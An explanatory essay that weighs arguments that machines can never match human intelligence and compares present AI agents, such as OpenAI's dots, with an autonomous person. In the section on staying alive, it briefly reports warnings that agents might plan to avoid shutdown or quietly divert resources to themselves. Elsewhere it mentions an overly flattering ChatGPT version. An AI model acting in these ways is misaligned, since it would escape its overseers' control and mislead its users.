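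None of the arguments that such a machine is possible limits the time or resources it may need. Turing's universal machine can have as much tape and take as many steps as it needs. The theorems about neural networks show that some network will do, but not how large it must be or how to train it. Evolution had an entire planet and hundreds of millions of years of animal life. Even so, we cannot infer that it was likely to succeed, because nobody would be around to ask on a planet where it had failed. For an agent in the world, needing too much time or too many resources can amount to failure. Dennett remarked that a creature which needed a million years to solve a problem would not be intelligent.

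How hard it is to emulate a brain depends on how much detail the model has to include. The task is enormous even if the model only needs to record which brain cells connect to which and how strongly, and it is far larger if the chemistry inside each cell matters as well.

But the difficulty of one route does not show that the machine is a long way off. Language models do not copy a brain or repeat evolution, and Rothschild recalls that few people in the mid-2010s expected them. Everything that Descartes, Turing and Dreyfus disagreed about affects only the first of the three probabilities multiplied together earlier.

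## Do mathematics or biology rule it out?

Someone can accept that people are wholly physical and still believe that no machine will ever match them. Researchers have argued that the right program may exist but would take billions of years to find, that living things can do something no program can, and that a theorem in logic already shows that minds differ from computers. If any of these arguments is sound, faster chips and better data will not enable machines to match people.

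### Learning from examples of behaviour

Language models learn from examples of what people have written. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that no method of this kind can produce human-like intelligence in a realistic amount of time. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle, but they claim that nobody can find it in practice.

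The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, such as a leaking dishwasher with turning off the water. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that meets this condition:

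Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a new situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and ten of them are things people might do about a leaking dishwasher. A program that picks at random will be right 1 per cent of the time, so Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than that. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as descriptions get longer, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Her method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success stays within a similar limit.

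Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the problem is intractable even with this very low standard. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 of them. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take 40 trillion years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. Van Rooij and colleagues show that Ingenia's problem is "NP-hard", and nearly all theorists believe such problems are intractable, although nobody has proved it.

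Their proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives a supply of examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver only has to work out which. The two cases are so different that this sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable too. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

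1. Suppose that a fast method for Ingenia's problem exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat the process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If not, no useful one does.
5. The fast method has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so there is no such method.

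Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in an exponentially large number of situations. They add that engineers cannot avoid this limit by building one ability at a time, because a fast way to build and join the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The weak point is the second step. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof needs a method that can learn from almost any source of examples, whereas Ingenia needs one that can learn from examples of human behaviour. The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance might come from something like a cipher, which hides any pattern, but human behaviour is full of patterns. Chess players, for instance, almost always make legal moves. So a method could fail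 on the cipher and still learn what people do about leaks.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also rule out tasks machines have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet" (a large collection of pictures). The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

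A type of problem can be hard in general while many problems of that type are easy. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver has to satisfy every condition on a list. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such lists, but there is one for lists in which each condition mentions only two things. To show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, van Rooij and colleagues would need a mathematical description of it, which nobody has. They would also have to allow for methods that tend by design to find the right sort of pattern. The network that learned to label photographs had a design that suited photographs, and some design might also suit human behaviour.

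The proof cannot be repaired by pointing out that people can work through a cipher with pen and paper, which makes some human behaviour as unpredictable as a cipher. Guerzhoy agrees that no machine could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key. But another person could not predict them either. To match the abilities of the person encrypting the messages, a machine would have to be able to use a cipher, which any laptop can do, but would not have to guess the key.

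Even a repaired proof would not show that the machine is out of reach. Intractability concerns situations that grow longer without limit, but a person meets only situations of limited length. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the problem may be solvable when situations are "trivially simple", but their theorem does not show whether a Tuesday evening in the woman's kitchen is that simple. Their low standard, doing better than chance, also makes their claims about existing systems hard to believe. A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands, and it picks one that a person might have written far more often than a random choice would. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that careful tests reveal many errors, but a system can make many errors and still do much better than chance.

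Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in the journal that published the original proof. Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Evolution, a physical process, produced creatures with human-level language. If doing so is intractable, either theorists are wrong about which problems are hard, or something astronomically unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reply to the claim that no process could feasibly produce human abilities. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from examples of human behaviour, which is not how evolution worked.

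The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every learnable pattern, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that a machine can learn human behaviour. That question is still open, and experiments are more likely to settle it than a proof of this kind.

### Modelling a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (first edition 2022), Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue that AGI, which they define as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is mathematically impossible. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. The university summarizes their case in two premises: human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside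 a computer.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts affect one another, it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, it behaves differently in different contexts, and even the range of states it can be in changes over time. Weather and living creatures are examples. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and their argument does not depend on anything non-physical in the brain. They argue that a computer can only run a model, and that nobody will ever have an adequate model of a person.

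*Why machines will still not rule the world* gives the argument a more exact form, using the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The paper takes an example of a process that fails this test from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler stakes all her money on each toss of a coin. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so across a large crowd of gamblers the average fortune grows by 5 per cent a round. But a gambler who starts with $100 and gets one head and one tail has $90. After 50 heads and 50 tails she has 52 cents. The average for the crowd is by then about $13,000, but that is because a few lucky people hold enormous fortunes, so it is a bad guide to what will happen to her.

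Machine learning also relies on averages. Engineers train a program until its average error on a sample is small, but mathematics guarantees similar results later only if later situations come from the same source as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition. The woman's son will have changed in two years, and the city may change how it handles parking fines. Nobody can guarantee that a program will cope with such changes, however well it did in training.

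That is correct, but a program without a guarantee may still succeed, and the woman has no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith observe that the brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. So a finite physical object can cope with a changing world. They would answer that the brain does not do this by running a model. But their conclusion requires showing that nothing a computer runs could do as well, and the lack of a guarantee does not show that. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, and a pocket calculator is enough to work out that nobody should play it for long. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are much less regular than this gamble. If so, they are hard for computers because they are irregular, and irregularity is a matter of degree.

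### Does a machine have to model the person it matches?

The second premise matters only if a machine needs a model of a person to do what a person does. For many activities, it clearly does not. A dishwasher cleans plates without a model of someone scrubbing them, and a machine that files the dental practice's bills does not have to reproduce what goes on in the woman's head while she files them.

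Caring for her son is a harder case, because he is a complex system. But the woman cannot predict him either. When he says he hates school, she makes a guess, asks a question, watches his face and changes her mind. Her picture of him is partial and often wrong, and she manages because she keeps correcting it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and they count language models among them. They say language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. Their argument that nobody can model the whole system does not rule out a machine that matches her range. To do that, they would have to show that no collection of partial models, corrected along the way, could be good enough.

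They also object to copying a brain. An exact simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure, and even a perfect one would reproduce only one path that the system might take. The measurement problem is a serious objection only to an exact copy, and a brain emulation does not need to be exact. The objection about a single path is much weaker, because the woman's own life is a single path, and a machine that followed one equally competent path would have matched her.

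Landgrebe and Smith predict that, in tests built to resist cheating, machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model reads. The prediction is already false if taken literally, since almost any long question is a new sequence, and language models routinely answer such questions. It is more plausible that models do worse as situations become less familiar. Landgrebe and Smith support this weaker version with problems in the tests that developers use. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official answers from memory. Memorised answers raised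 the models' scores, but some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which lowered them. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests do not prove their thesis.

The word "never" in Landgrebe and Smith's title depends on a forecast about mathematics. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take "a revolution in mathematics" more significant than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe were "not holding our breath". No theorem forbids such a revolution. They have a good argument for expecting a program to become less reliable when people train it once and then leave it in a changing world, but this falls far short of proving that machines can never match the breadth of human activity.

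### New uses for a screwdriver

Another group of critics starts from biology. An affordance is a possibility for action that a thing or situation offers to a particular agent. For example, a chair lets an adult sit and a toddler climb. Kauffman and Roli (2021) argue in *The World Is Not a Theorem* that set theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with collections, cannot capture affordances. They conclude that nobody could deduce from such a theory how life will evolve, because organisms keep finding new opportunities and adapting to them. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) turned this reasoning into an argument against artificial general intelligence, here meaning a machine with the open-ended resourcefulness of a living creature.

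A kitchen screwdriver can drive screws, open tins of paint and scrape dirt out of a dishwasher's hinge. It can also wedge a window, make holes in the soil for bean seeds or, taped to a broom handle, fish a toy from under the fridge. Somebody can always add to this list, because the uses depend on what else is in the room and on what a person wants. Unlike the whole numbers, which also go on for ever, the uses have no rule for getting from one to the next, such as from opening paint tins to planting beans.

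The argument against machines then needs two more premises. One is that an algorithm can only choose among possibilities its designers set in advance, so it can never find a new use. The other is that organisms can find new uses because they have goals of their own. *Naturalizing relevance realization* traces these goals to how living things are organised. An organism has to keep producing and repairing itself, so some things are good or bad for it, and what it notices depends on its needs. Its goals, its actions and the affordances around it keep changing one another, and the paper maintains that no algorithm can fully capture this process.

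The argument depends mostly on its premise about algorithms, which is doubtful. Nobody can list every sentence of English, but a short program can produce a sentence that no one has written before. A defender might object that nothing fixes the possible uses of a screwdriver in advance, as grammar fixes the possible sentences, but people can describe those uses in sentences. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of a hundred words, and they include a description of every use that anyone could explain in a hundred words of that vocabulary. A language model can produce any of these strings, so the hard part is picking a good one out of an immense number of bad ones.

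Language models are fairly good at finding new uses for things. Suppose the woman wants to hang a picture rail and her only tools are a screwdriver and some string. She asks a model how to mark a vertical line on the wall, and it suggests hanging the screwdriver from the string. Plumb lines are ancient, so the model may only be applying something it has read, but the same is true of most human ingenuity. Models also answer stranger questions that no text could have prepared them for, such as the one about a toilet roll on a tilted table. Anyone who claims that machines can never find a new use has to define finding one in a way that the woman herself would satisfy.

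The objection has more force when nobody gives the machine the problem. In the example, the woman noticed the problem, chose the goal and listed the objects. To match her, a machine would have to notice for itself that the screwdriver in the drawer would solve a problem it had at that moment. People can imagine what an object would be good for even if they have never used it that way. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* assumes that a system can compute such insights from memories of what its actions did to objects. It gives the example of a macaque that uses a rock as a hammer, and proposes a design that might let a robot learn the same skill through experience. The paper offers a design rather than a working robot, but it describes a difficulty that engineers can work on.

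A robot also has an advantage over a program that only manipulates symbols, because it acts in the world. It can push, pry and drop things and discover what happens, so its designers do not have to foresee the results. Old body parts gain new uses through evolution in roughly this way, as variations arise and the ones that work persist, with no list of possible uses and no understanding. Nobody can predict which uses will turn up, but that is no reason to think a machine cannot find them.

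### Whose goals?

The biological premise may still be true of people. Perhaps the woman ultimately cares about her kitchen floor because she is a living creature that has to look after itself. But that doesn't mean only living creatures can find new uses for things. A plumber who frees a customer's jammed valve with a bent fork has discovered a use for the fork while pursuing somebody else's goal. The customer's wish for hot water was enough to make the fork interesting to him. A defender of the premise can say that the plumber takes on other people's goals only because he has to earn a living. Even if that is why he took the job, it doesn't explain how he thought of using the fork.

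A machine without needs might lack a reason to keep looking for opportunities when it has no instructions. A standing goal, such as looking after the house, would give it one. Whether the machine would ever replace that goal with a better one is a question about strong autonomy. The argument from affordances does not settle that question, because it gives no reason to think that revising goals requires a metabolism.

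In *Emergence of Organisms* (2020), Roli and Kauffman acknowledge that robots can already explore hostile environments with a high degree of self-sufficiency, make plans and learn, but they describe the gap between living and artificial systems as "still huge". An engineer could agree with this and hope to narrow the gap. Even if the 2022 argument is right that only self-producing systems can be fully resourceful, somebody might build an artificial system that produces and repairs itself.

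### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments comes from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula, the formula would be false. So a system that proves only truths cannot prove it, which means the formula is true.

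Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates people from machines. He wrote that every machine is "a concrete instantiation of a formal system", so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true but that we can see to be true. He concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind.

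The physicist Roger Penrose later gave a version that applies to a person's own reasoning, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes in summary. Suppose a formal system *F* captures everything I can work out. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning it never leads me to anything false. So *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, which is *F* plus the statement "I am *F*". I can then see that the Gödel formula for *F*′ is true. But *F*′ cannot prove that formula, even though it should contain everything I can work out by assuming that I am *F*. Penrose concludes that no such system captures my reasoning.

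Both arguments require a person to know that the system in question is reliable. Gödel's reasoning shows that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel formula is true, and a machine can prove this too. To assert the formula itself, a person has to know that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a few simple axioms, but it is a strong claim about a system complicated enough to match a whole human mind, since people often contradict themselves and rarely notice at the time.

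The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports numerous objections to the argument. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) formulates the refutation as theorems, one of which implies that the arithmetic Lucas would end up with is inconsistent. Krajewski adds that Gödel and other leading logicians did not think the incompleteness theorems alone show that the mind is not a machine.

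Even if the argument succeeded, it would hardly limit the breadth of a machine's activity. It would show that for each machine there is at least one formula that a person can prove and the machine cannot. Most people live full lives without hearing of a Gödel formula, and a machine that could prove none of them could still hold a job, run a household and bring up a child. Lucas and Penrose asked whether a machine could be a complete model of the mind, but a machine can match the breadth of human activity without being one.

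### How far each argument reaches

None of these arguments covers all machines if the word is used broadly enough to include people. Landgrebe and Smith write that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but their reasons concern mathematical models and the computers that run them. Lucas also wrote about "machines", but he meant devices that embody a formal system.

| Argument | What it would rule out, if sound | What it would leave open |
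|---|---|---|
| Van Rooij and colleagues, on learning | Finding a human-like program from examples of behaviour, by any present or future method | Copying a brain, or using some other kind of information |
| Landgrebe and Smith, on models | Any computer | An artificial system that does not work by computing |
| Landgrebe and Smith, on changing conditions | Reliable performance from a program that trains once on a fixed body of data | A system that keeps learning |
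| Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, on new uses | Any machine that only runs an algorithm | An artificial organism that produces and repairs itself |
| Lucas and Penrose, on Gödel's theorem | Any computer, as a complete model of the mind | A machine that does everything in an ordinary week; for Penrose, also one that uses physical processes no computer can reproduce |

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues and the argument about changing conditions both target the way developers train most systems today. The argument about changing conditions holds up best. It gives a reason to doubt that more training on a fixed collection of text would be enough to produce a machine with human-scale autonomy, but no reason to think such a machine is impossible.

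Guerzhoy sorted the best-known objections to language models by the kind of limit they involve. Some critics hold that no computer could produce human-level language, and others that a computer would take too long to do so. To his surprise, many of the objections amounted to the narrower claim that language models cannot learn the skill from a realistic amount of data. Experiments can test that claim, but they can't show that every possible computer will fail. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone proves it possible.

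## How do present goal-directed systems differ from an autonomous person?

Nobody has shown that mathematics or biology rules out a machine with human-scale autonomy, so it makes sense to examine what existing machines lack, starting with the example of an ordinary errand.

Suppose the woman paid $899 for a television three weeks ago, and the same shop now sells it for $599. Some shops refund the difference to customers who ask in time. To claim it herself, she would have to find the receipt, read the policy and fill in a form, so she tells an AI agent to get the refund.

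### One errand, round by round

The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program wrapped around it. The model only produces text. Chai and Railton (2025) explain in *Agency in Humans and AI* that a language model on its own can act only by responding to prompts. The program lets the model use tools. It sends the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the woman's request and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a search of her email. The model replies by naming a tool and what to do with it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model.

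This loop continues until the model writes a final answer instead of naming a tool, or until the program reaches a limit on time, money or the number of rounds. A model can read only so much text at once, so many agents also keep a store of notes that they can reread days later. The errand might go like this:

| Round | What the model asks for | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A search of her email for the receipt | She paid $899 on 14 November |
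| 2 | The shop's page for that television | It now costs $599 |
| 3 | The shop's price-match policy | The shop refunds the difference for 30 days, but only on its own stock |
| 4 | A second look at the receipt | The seller was the shop itself |
| 5 | A note to claim $300 by 14 December | The program saves the note |
| 6 | Permission to send the claim form | She approves |
| 7 | Submission of the form | The shop promises a decision within five days |
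| 8 | Five days later, a search of her card statement | The shop has paid her $300 |

The woman supplied the goal and gave the agent access to her email and card statement. Either she or the developer required it to get permission before sending a form. Her request also set the test of success, because "get me the difference back" means that $300 has to arrive. An agent that stopped after round 7 would have reported success too early. If she had only asked it to "see what you can do about the television", the model would have had to decide what counted as finished, and a polite email to the shop might have been enough.

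The agent worked out everything in between. It checked who the seller was because of what it read in round 3, without being told to, and no programmer had written a procedure for television refunds. Chai and Railton describe a similar errand, in which an agent must buy someone a cinema ticket for a given evening. Without further prompting, it might look up what is showing, read reviews, consider what the person has liked before, and pay.

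### Agents that start without a request

Dots are personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026 and opened to many more subscribers on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot pursues a refund without being asked. The dot finds a lower price, checks the shop's policy and starts the refund request once the user approves.

Each dot, an AI agent, has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). The technology reporter Sabrina Ortiz had been "one of the biggest skeptics" of such agents. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), she describes setting up a dot and then, without typing anything else, receiving observations that "honestly amazed" her.

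A dot can still work by the same kind of loop when a clock or an incoming message starts it instead of a user's request. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports that dots run scheduled checks between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) also describe automations that begin when something changes in a connected app, such as new information arriving in a channel.

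People, like dots, need something to prompt them to act. The woman gets up from her phone call because she hears water dripping. But she can respond to almost anything that happens near her, while a dot can respond only to what reaches it through the apps somebody has connected.

Dots are much more restricted in how they can act. Keverenge reports that they use read-only tools for unprompted research, that users can block particular actions, and that some jobs, such as changing a password, always stay with the user. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices. The user picks one, and the dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it.

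The dot could have ordered dinner alone. Placing the order is the easiest step, but OpenAI built the dot to leave it to the user.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement, and they name each of the five levels on their scale after the user's role. To show that the level is a design decision, they imagine an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level and receives the same request, to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

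| Level | The user's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks which topics to pursue and whether its sources are reliable. The user can comment but may be unable to take over. |
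| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a decision confirmed. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log or switch it off, and nothing else. |

A dot that fills in a refund form and waits for approval behaves like a Level 4 agent. It does not fit the scale perfectly, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and nobody requested the refund. The closest thing to an initial request is the general goal the user gives a dot at the start. In its release notes, OpenAI tells new users to choose this goal, along with the apps the dot may use and the actions it may take without asking.

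Developers have good reasons to stay below Level 5. Feng and colleagues warn that small errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. They also warn that at Level 4, users may stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent presents.

A user who does pay attention may help the agent by catching its mistakes. Suppose the woman rejects one form in twenty because of a mistake, such as a claim for a television she has already returned. Without the approval step, the agent would send those forms, and its chance of completing 20 errands without a mistake would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

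Feng and colleagues propose a test of how much help an agent needs. Testers choose a pass mark and first let the agent attempt the tasks alone. If it falls short, they add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, an agent that scored 75 alone, 84 with approvals and 93 with advice would be at Level 3. The test is sensible, but it measures how much involvement the agent needs, which depends on its ability, whereas their definition concerns how much involvement its developers designed in. A comparison between machines and people requires what the test measures.

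If OpenAI relaxed its rules and let a dot spend the woman's money and send messages in her name without asking, some differences between the two would disappear, but others would remain.

### Where goals come from

People still set most of the goals of AI agents, which are free only to choose sub-goals and carry out plans, according to a May 2025 paper (updated July 2026) by Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan. They add that agency doesn't require this limit, since people and other animals also form and change their final goals.

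Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, have slightly more freedom because they can choose which task to do, but they choose tasks that serve somebody else. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo of OpenAI wrote that assistants should understand people's goals and help to reach them without waiting for a prompt. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced dots, he compared delegating work to one with delegating it to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Good chiefs of staff show plenty of initiative, but at work they use it for their employer's purposes.

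Researchers have also built systems that set goals for themselves. Voyager, a 2023 program that plays the video game Minecraft, uses a language model to propose its own next task, such as making a better pickaxe, based on its current items and skills. Chai and Railton mention newer "Absolute Zero" systems, in which a model writes programming problems for itself and learns by trying to solve them. The model gets no reward for setting problems it always or never solves, and the most reward for problems it solves only occasionally.

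These programs generate their own goals, but their designers decided what makes a goal worth having. Voyager's instructions are to discover as many different things as possible, and Absolute Zero rewards problems of a useful difficulty. Evolution did something similar to people by making children curious. The woman also wants money, company, sleep and her son's happiness, which often conflict, whereas Voyager has only one aim. Designers could give a machine more aims and let them compete, so this looks like a difference of degree.

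### Changing one's mind about a goal

People can also decide that they have been pursuing the wrong thing. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of this ability in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He imagined two addicts who crave a drug equally. One wants to be free of the craving, while the other, whom he called a "wanton", has no view about whether to go on having it. The wanton may be good at planning how to get the drug, but does not care which desires he acts on.

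The woman has a second-order desire if she notices that she always agrees to extra shifts and wishes she were less eager to please. This kind of reflection is Boden's third dimension of autonomy.

A language model can easily write a paragraph about whether its goal is a good one, but the paragraph may not change anything. An agent's behaviour depends partly on written instructions and partly on dispositions that training put into the model's weights. A developer could let an agent edit its own instructions, but an agent that only writes notes cannot change its dispositions. Suppose the woman tells a dot to keep the household's spending under $4,000 a month, and in March it finds that this would mean cancelling her son's swimming lessons. It could suggest raising the limit, or raise the limit itself if she allowed that.

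Chai and Railton give an example of a disposition that went wrong. OpenAI once altered ChatGPT to make it more agreeable, and it became so flattering that the company withdrew the new version. The company corrected the fault, whereas a person with the same fault might have noticed people rolling their eyes, disliked what she had become and gradually stopped.

People also find it difficult to change their own desires, and many never manage it. Chai and Railton think neural networks can in principle learn models of themselves and use them to work out which of their internal processes are likely to cause harm. A system that could do this and then retrain itself would have something that works like second-order desires. Whether it would really *want* to be different is much less clear. Anyone who thinks wanting requires feeling will see a difference in kind between this machine and a reformed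 person, even if both change their behaviour in exactly the same way.

### Plans that last for years

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people need plans as well as desires because they cannot work everything out at the moment of acting. Suppose the woman has decided to qualify as a bookkeeper within two years. Her plan is incomplete, since she has not chosen next year's courses, but it already settles some things. She no longer considers other uses for her Thursday evenings, and her father knows not to expect her then. The plan is also fairly stable. She does not reconsider it every week, though she would if her son fell seriously ill.

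An agent can write such a plan in its notes and read it again each time it runs. OpenAI says dots can take on "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching for a suitable apartment or looking for customers as a small business grows. These jobs have no natural end, so they resemble the woman's life more than handling a refund does.

Nobody knows yet whether a dot can keep to a plan for years, because the first dots are just over two months old. There are at least two reasons for doubt. An agent's notes may record that Thursdays are for class but not why, and it would need the reason if the college moved the class to Tuesday. OpenAI could also replace the model underneath a dot, and a different model might draw other conclusions from the same notes. But people also forget their reasons and change over the years, and better records would help a machine with both problems. Chai and Railton consider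 it an open question how far larger models alone will produce reliable long-term planning. Long-term planning therefore looks like a difference of degree, which people can measure by leaving agents running.

### Learning that outlasts the task

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, contend that language models cannot learn from experience as it happens and stay as their training left them. This was a fair description of chatbots that began every conversation afresh, but it is less accurate for agents with a memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes agents with persistent memory, files and tools. A dot has the same memory whether its user reaches it by text message or in the ChatGPT app. If the user tells it that her father hates morning appointments, it can use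 this months later.

Notes are a limited form of learning, however. Most of what the woman gained by replacing the dishwasher hose is physical and perceptual skill, which is hard to write down. An agent that has struggled with a shop's refund form can note that the order number goes in the second box. This will help it with that form, but it will get better at forms in general only if it also draws a general lesson and finds the right note when it needs it. As notes accumulate, finding the relevant one becomes a small version of the frame problem.

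Some systems store more than facts. When Voyager writes code that works, such as a routine for fighting a zombie, it saves the code and can build later routines out of it. This is closer to acquiring a skill, although the language model inside Voyager never changes. Chai and Railton also describe test-time training, in which a system adapts while it works on a task. This changes the model's weights, and the system retains what it learned if the developer saves the new weights.

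A company whose model serves millions of people has trouble letting it keep what it learns from each of them, because a lesson from one household could make the model worse for another. Giving each user a separate copy would cost more and make safety harder to check. Present products therefore differ from people partly because of how companies run their models. They also differ because networks that learn something new often get worse at what they knew before, a technical problem that remains unsolved. Neither seems to be a fundamental difference. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached championship level at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from, so machines can learn from the results of their own actions. It is harder for them to do so throughout an unpredictable life, where no fixed rules determine whether an action succeeded.

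### Staying alive and having a body

The woman spends much of her week meeting her own needs. She eats, sleeps, earns money and sees a dentist. A dot does none of this. OpenAI supplies its computer and electricity, and the dot stops running if OpenAI withdraws them.

An agent could do more to support itself, for example by earning money online and using it to rent a computer. Feng and colleagues note that some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn its own revenue as a warning sign. Chai and Railton warn that agents may plan to avoid being switched off, or quietly divert resources to themselves, because they cannot finish their work otherwise.

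Even then, the agent would protect itself because it had a task to complete. In living creatures the order is roughly the reverse. Those that failed to look after themselves died out, and most of what animals pursue can be traced to that. A program also isn't harmed if nobody runs it for a year, and somebody can start an exact copy of it. This may be a real difference of kind between software and organisms, and it is the one that matters most to Jaeger and others who argue from biology. But as the example of the plumber with the bent fork showed, a system can be resourceful on behalf of something other than its own survival.

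The lack of a body is a more practical limitation. Chai and Railton divide AI agents into three classes. Digital agents, such as programs that write code, work entirely inside computers and are the most commercially mature. Perceptual agents sense the physical world but mostly act through screens and speech, like smart glasses that tell the wearer which part to unscrew. Embodied agents, such as robots and self-driving cars, move themselves or other objects. Chai and Railton find that these are still mostly in research or early use.

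Keeping a kitchen stocked illustrates the difficulty. A dot could order the milk. A household robot would also have to open the fridge, move the jar that is hiding the yoghurt, find the date on the lid, throw away what has expired and put everything else back, without knocking anything over or bumping into the child. An adult would hardly consider this a task. Machines with bodies do exist, so they differ from the woman in how much they can do with those bodies.

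### Do these systems have any autonomy at all?

Formosa and colleagues hold that present AI systems have neither genuine agency nor genuine autonomy. To have agency, they say, a system must perceive and respond to its surroundings, act without constant direction, and change its behaviour through experience. They argue that a bacterium meets these requirements because it keeps adjusting its movements to survive. In their view, an AI system does not, because it pursues objectives that people programmed in advance and cannot go beyond its training.

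The television errand suggests that this view underestimates such systems. The agent changed course when it read the shop's policy, and nobody had programmed it to seek refunds. The comparison with the bacterium is also a problem, because natural selection set the bacterium's goal of survival as firmly as any engineer could, and the bacterium cannot reconsider it. If goals that come from outside disqualify a machine, they should disqualify the bacterium too.

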